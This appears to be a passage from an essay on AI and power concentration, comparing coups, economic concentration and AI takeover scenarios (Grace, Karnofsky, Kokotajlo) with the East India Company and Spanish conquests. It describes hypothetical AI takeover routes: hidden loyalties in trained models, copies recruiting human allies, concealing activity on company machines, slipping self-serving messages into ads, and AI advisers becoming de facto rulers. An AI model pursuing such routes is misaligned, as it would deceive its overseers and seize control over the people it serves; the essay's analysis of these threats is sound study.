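- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, to develop weapons or to break into other people's computers.

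The proposed safeguards are mostly meant to restore the power to refuse. Developers and governments would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse orders that would help with a coup. Independent experts would inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and several bodies would share access to the strongest ones.

AI could in principle be a better safeguard against illegal orders than people. Because human soldiers differ, some will usually obey such an order, but if all of an army's machines run the same well-trained model, they may all refuse. However, a single hidden loyalty in that model could put the whole army under someone's secret control, so the safeguard depends on how well training is controlled. Leaders who want to seize power are the least likely to accept rules requiring this safeguard, and everyone else will find it easier to insist on them before anyone has an automated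 army.

The report's history is sound, since coups have depended on cooperation. Its claims about AI are reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. It is also unclear how far a plotter could trust such systems. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone attempting a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for the AI systems to seize power, because he would have to give them weapons and authority and would have few people left to control them. Another comment said that if the systems handed power back to him, that would at least show that AI developers had learned to make AI do what it is told. Like Hume's emperor, the plotter would depend on his guards, but he would understand their minds less well than the emperor understood those of his men.

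### Concentration without a coup

*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by Hadshar (2025) for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Rulers' need for cooperation has therefore not guaranteed ordinary people much say, though over 2 billion do live in electoral democracies. Hadshar's summary of the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, argues that automation would make this worse by reducing the value of human labour and giving small groups large AI workforces. One developer might also gain a huge advantage over the rest.

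None of this requires anyone to break the law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote and the candidate who offers the most attractive handouts wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. Michael Ross compared 113 states in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government funded by oil has less need to tax people, and a teachers' strike won't cut off its revenue. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed Ross's finding in 2011, after following individual countries over a much longer period and finding no such effect. Norway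 was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people even when the government depends less on their work.

Readers have criticised the profile for leaving out the option of banning superintelligent AI until people know how to use it well. They have also asked for more detail on how AI could distort people's beliefs, which is probably the hardest part of the argument to test. If a small group could lead people to support whatever it wanted, they would still have the power to refuse but would never use it.

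### An AI system acting for itself

Someone who commands loyal AI already has citizenship, property and perhaps an army, while an AI system acting for itself starts with none of these. Grace stresses that people get most of their power from their place in society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. What a person can do today depends heavily on whether they have a job, citizenship or the presidency, and people can decide not to give an AI system any of these.

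AI systems would also have trouble getting money. If people own the systems, they will keep what the systems earn, and the systems will have no wages to save. Grace adds that employers have reason to avoid workers whose motives they can't check, even workers who are very good at their jobs. An AI system might still gain some influence through its work, for example by slipping a message that suits its own aims into the advertisements it writes. It might also persuade people that it belonged to an oppressed minority and deserved power. Grace accepts that AI systems might take control in the long run if they kept improving and nothing else changed.

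Karnofsky makes the contrary case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked people, leaving aside why they would attack. He assumes that they are no smarter than skilled humans, but that training one takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he uses, the developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year on the computers that trained it. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Starting from 5 per cent, the copies would need to double four or five times to equal that population.

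People could switch off the computers that AI systems run on, but Karnofsky thinks a large population of these systems would probably find a way round this. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and the allies could rent buildings and computers in their own names. The AI systems might also hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. They would avoid hopeless attacks, as people planning a revolution do, and could earn money and develop weapons from a few safe places until they were strong enough to fight.

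In this scenario, AI systems would still need human cooperation, but less of it. People would build the computers without knowing what they were for, and only a few people out of 8 billion would need to help the AI systems knowingly. In the selectorate model, those few are a small coalition with many possible replacements. Grace's argument therefore works well against an AI system that needs society's general consent, but less well against one that needs only a few corrupt or frightened people.

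But Karnofsky also assumes that AI systems everywhere, including most of those people would use to defend themselves, cooperate against humans. Researchers don't yet know whether even copies of one system would keep the same goals for long. If many systems stayed loyal to their owners, they could report the others. The rebels would also have to keep their computers running after a fight with the people who supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips.

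### What would have to be automated

A person who wants to seize power most needs to replace the soldiers, police and officials who could stop him. He might not need to replace them all, since a few units that are certain to obey can sometimes defeat many that hesitate. He could leave farmers and chip makers in their jobs and pay or force them to work. To do without people altogether, an AI system would need far more, including robots that could run power stations, mines and chip factories and build more robots.

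Neither kind of automation was close to complete in late 2026. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people build, launch and repair them. The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. Chip factories employ tens of thousands of workers, and AI companies still need human researchers. No major legal system lets an AI system own property in its own name, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow software to control a company with no human members.

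Automation has gone furthest in programming and other office work. An organisation can therefore write software, analyse documents or draft plans in secret with fewer people than it needed ten years ago. That leaves fewer people who might refuse to take part or reveal the work, although the organisation would still need people to carry weapons.

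## Cases in which a small organisation conquered a large society

An organisation that lacks soldiers can sometimes recruit them from the society it wants to conquer. The English East India Company did this in eighteenth-century India, as Spanish adventurers had in Mexico and Peru two centuries earlier. These conquests are the best historical evidence that a small group can overpower a much larger population.

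### The Company before 1757

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, under a royal charter, to trade with Asia. According to SBS's *How one company of 35 people held sway over 200 million in India*, which draws on the historian William Dalrymple, it took over the Mughal Empire from a single London office with 35 staff. That figure excludes nearly everyone who did the work, including the Company's clerks and soldiers in India. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company had never been only a business. By the late seventeenth century it governed Madras and Bombay, where it ran courts, collected taxes and kept troops.

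In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to ask the emperor for a pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. By the 1750s the Company was stronger, but the empire had changed more. It had broken into rival states, and the emperor controlled very little of it.

### How the Company took Bengal

In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it with the help of Royal Navy ships and soldiers from a royal regiment. He then joined a plot against Siraj. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, wanted a new ruler, and Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, agreed to betray Siraj in return for the throne.

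The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, including 2,100 Indian soldiers known as sepoys. Siraj had roughly 50,000, but Mir Jafar commanded a large part of that army and kept it out of the battle, and the Company won with fewer than 30 dead. The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. Since most of Siraj's army never fought, Plassey is better evidence that a conspiracy can defeat a ruler than that a small army can.

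According to the National Army Museum, around 7,000 East India Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents at the Battle of Buxar in 1764 because they had better training and weapons. But Peers (1995), in *Between Mars and Mammon*, reports that historians have largely rejected explanations based on technology, since the British had no clear technological advantage until the mid-nineteenth century. Better training could still explain the victory without a large advantage in weapons.

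The Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, was on the losing side at Buxar, and in 1765 he granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. He could hardly have refused, but Pillai notes in *East India Company* that the Company needed him to endorse its acts, because nobody else in India represented anything like the law. Clive expected the taxes to leave a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company could now buy Indian cloth with these taxes instead of silver shipped from Britain.

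### What made conquest pay

The taxes also paid for soldiers. The Company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, and the figures in the encyclopedia article *Indian Army* add up to 18,230 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. The combined force grew by about 5 per cent a year, doubling about every 14 years. By 1824 it had reached about 200,000, according to a textbook from NIOS, India's national open school.

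The Company's army was roughly twice the size of Britain's regular army in the 1820s, after peacetime cuts had reduced the regular army to around 100,000. Popular histories often give this ratio for about 1803, which is probably wrong, because Britain was then at war with Napoleon and its regular army was about as large as the Company's.

Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. Richard Holmes's *Sahib* puts their number at just under 200,000 in 1837, when India had about 37,000 European soldiers. The Company paid its Indian soldiers more regularly than most Indian rulers paid theirs, so joining it was often the safer choice.

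It also got other rulers to pay for its troops, through agreements called subsidiary alliances. These typically worked as follows:

1. The Company offered to protect a ruler and stationed troops in his territory.
2. The ruler paid for the troops and gave up an independent foreign policy.
3. If he fell behind with the payments, the Company took some of his land instead.
4. The taxes from that land paid for more troops.

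In 1801, for example, the ruler of Awadh in northern India gave up about half his territory in this way.

Indian bankers lent money to the East India Company. In *The Anarchy* (2019), Dalrymple attributes much of the Company's success to them. The Company was a safer borrower than a ruler who might lose his throne, because it had a steady income from taxes. Each conquest increased that income, which made it easier to borrow for the next war.

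Indian states copied the East India Company's methods. Mysore and the Marathas, a confederation of princes in western and central India, hired European officers, drilled their infantry and cast good cannon. But they couldn't raise as much money as the Company, and during the war of 1803 it persuaded many of the Marathas' European officers to change sides.

The Company's opponents, like Qin's in ancient China, failed to stay united. In 1780 Mysore, the Marathas and the state of Hyderabad agreed to fight the Company together, and Mysore destroyed a Company force near Madras. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, broke up the alliance by making separate deals with its members. Ten years later the Marathas and Hyderabad helped the Company defeat Mysore. *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War* (Pemble, 2009) compares the Company and the Marathas in 1803 to finalists who had each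 eliminated other competitors. Even then Holkar, one of the main Maratha princes, stayed out of the war while the Company defeated two others, and he had to fight the Company alone the next year.

### Employees with their own aims

The Company had a severe agency problem because its employees earned low salaries and made most of their income by trading for themselves. In *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014), the sociologist Emily Erikson argues that this private trade helped the Company before 1757, because captains looking for their own profit found new ports and passed on what they learned.

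After Plassey, private trade by East India Company employees caused wars. Employees in Bengal claimed that their trade was exempt from local customs duties, which let them undercut Indian merchants. Mir Qasim, who had replaced Mir Jafar as ruler, responded in 1763 by abolishing the duties for everyone. This would have removed the employees' advantage, and the dispute led to the war that ended at the Battle of Buxar.

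The directors in London couldn't prevent such wars, because a letter to India took around six months to arrive. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered Mysore and attacked the Marathas while the Company's debts rose sharply. By the time the directors recalled him in 1805, he had made the Company the strongest power in India. Peers finds that London later worried about the cost and independence of the army in India, but only partly succeeded in restraining it.

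Losing control of its officers therefore reduced the Company's profits, but it remained as dangerous to its neighbours. The officers were already there, knew the local disputes and stood to gain from victory, while the shareholders bore much of the cost.

### How Parliament took control

The costs caught up with the Company in 1772. A famine in Bengal had killed at least a million people in 1769 and 1770, military spending had risen, and the directors had paid larger dividends than the Company could afford. When a banking crisis hit London, it couldn't pay its debts. The government lent it £1.4 million in 1773, and Parliament used the opportunity to start taking control:

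- The Regulating Act of 1773 created the post of governor-general, with a council whose first members Parliament named. The directors had to show ministers their letters from India about taxes and war.
- An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of the Company's civil and military policy.
- An act of 1813 ended its monopoly on trade with India, and another in 1833 ended its trade altogether. It went on governing India for the British state.
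- An act of 1858 transferred its territory and armies to the Crown.

The company submitted to all this without a fight, even though it had more than 200,000 soldiers. Its soldiers were in India, but its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, and it depended on the Royal Navy to protect its ships. Its charter also expired every 20 years or so, and only Parliament could renew it.

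*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) compares the Company with today's technology companies and cites it as proof that a private organisation can acquire its own army, government and taxes. The paper also lists ways a state could restrain an AI developer, such as cutting off its electricity or chip supply. Like the vote on the Company's charter, these measures work without a battle, as long as the state acts while the developer still depends on it.

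The last transfer of power followed a mutiny in the Bengal army, whose sepoys rebelled at Meerut in May 1857. Within months the revolt had spread across much of northern India. A British observer quoted by Peers had warned that "our power rests exclusively on the fidelity of this native army". *Indian Army* attributes the revolt to slow promotion, poorly paid service in distant wars, and fears that British rule threatened caste and religion. The Bengal army had recruited mostly upper-caste Hindus from around Awadh, and their shared background made it easier for them to act together.

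British rule in India survived the rebellion of 1857 because many soldiers and rulers in the region cooperated with the British. Most of the Madras and Bombay armies stayed loyal, newly recruited Punjabi soldiers fought the rebels, and several Indian princes and the kingdom of Nepal sent help. Afterwards the government recruited from a wider mix of groups so that no single group could dominate the army.

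### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, wanting to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He took its emperor hostage, but in 1520 a revolt drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. When he attacked the city again in May 1521, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies and about 1,000 Spaniards, who made up about 1 per cent of his army.

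Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 men in 1532, during a devastating epidemic. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war for the throne. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital, Cuzco. Spain didn't complete the conquest until 1572.

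### The conquests as precedents for AI

These figures come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The Spaniards had better weapons and armour, but they were never stronger than everyone in Mexico combined, and their enemies sometimes came close to killing them all. Kokotajlo cited their conquest in reply to people who thought that an AI system starting with few resources would need almost godlike powers to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

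Kokotajlo thinks technology wasn't enough for the Spaniards to win. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Spaniards also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while Atahualpa had never dealt with people like Pizarro.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given the same year, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror can defeat his rivals one at a time, recruiting the survivors of each to fight the next. A small advantage can decide whether each campaign leaves him stronger or weaker, and so whether he conquers almost nothing or everyone within reach.

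An AI system might follow the same path by advising one human faction and helping it defeat the others. Kokotajlo suggests that AI advisers could end up as the real rulers, with loyal humans putting down revolts by other humans. The system might not need new weapons, only better software for drones, intelligence work and propaganda.

His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, which makes him a better example than Cortés of a conqueror with a modest technological lead. He won less than Cortés, though. He held only ports, and his failure to take Aden in 1513 left the Red Sea trade route open to his competitors.

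### Disease, allies and Spain

Critics reply that smallpox was a major cause of the Spanish victories. It arrived in Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and it spread through the empire before his final attack. Kokotajlo points out that it also killed Cortés's allies, that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He adds that if a society 10,000 times as strong as the invading force lost 90 per cent of its strength, it would still be 1,000 times as strong. But a society that loses that many people may also lose its leaders and its ability to organise an army, so its strength may fall by more than its population. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

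The role of local allies is a stronger objection. The people of Tlaxcala were enemies of the Aztecs before Cortés arrived. They saw the war as a fight against the strongest state in the region, with the Spaniards as partners they had chosen, and they supplied most of the soldiers. On this view, the conquest was largely a Mexican war that left the Spaniards in power. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that conquerors win through alliances, but it weakens the claim that a tiny force defeated an empire.

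The Spaniards also had the support of a state. Ships brought men, horses and gunpowder throughout both conquests, though Kokotajlo is right that Spain committed only a tiny part of its strength. He accepts that claiming to represent a great king may have been essential for getting audiences with the emperors. An AI system acting for itself could not claim to represent anyone powerful, unless it pretended to speak for its owner.

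The conquerors' skill is also hard to judge. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs presented their conquests as a just war, and men trying to justify their actions may also have exaggerated their cunning. Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, but he later read several histories and kept his conclusion.

He also says that there were few failed attempts, but several were serious. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated eight years earlier, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for centuries. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Canton in 1521 and 1522. European methods worked best where an empire had one capital to seize and many resentful subjects.

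### Which limits held

| Limit | East India Company | Cortés and Pizarro |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cost | Nearly bankrupted the Company but didn't stop conquest | Spaniards fought one another, which only delayed the conquest |
| Knowledge | Failed, because officers on the spot and Indian partners knew enough | Failed, because interpreters and allies supplied it |
| Growth and copying | Held in part, since rivals copied its infantry but not its finances | Failed, because local armies had too little time to adapt |
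| Rivals | Failed in India but held in Britain | Failed in America but held in Spain |
| Cooperation | Failed until 1857, when much of the Bengal army rebelled | Failed, because many local people preferred the Spaniards at first |

The conquerors' lack of local knowledge did little to protect the societies they conquered, because they left most of the governing to local people. The Spaniards didn't speak the local languages at first, but they kept many local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

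The invaders' need for cooperation did not prevent these conquests, because people could cooperate for their own reasons without wanting foreign rule. A sepoy wanted regular pay, a banker wanted interest, and a Tlaxcalan wanted revenge on the Aztecs. By the time the invaders broke their promises, the local powers that might have punished them were weaker and more divided.

### Conquerors who still had superiors

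None of these conquests came close to covering the world. In 1858 the Company's own territory covered just over 1 per cent of the world's land, though it held a much larger share of the world's people. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a reader asked why no empire had ever covered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One answer was that a growing empire has to communicate over longer distances and in more languages, and its members have less reason to stay united as their enemies become weaker and more distant. Faster communication would reduce the first problem, but it would not give members more reason to stay united.

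The conquerors also remained subject to a stronger power at home, so their success can't show what someone with no superior could do. The Spanish Crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and Portugal replaced Albuquerque in 1515. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled in 1544 and controlled Peru for about three years, until the king sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with authority to pardon anyone who changed sides. When their armies met in 1548, most of Gonzalo's men deserted, and Gasca had him executed the next day.
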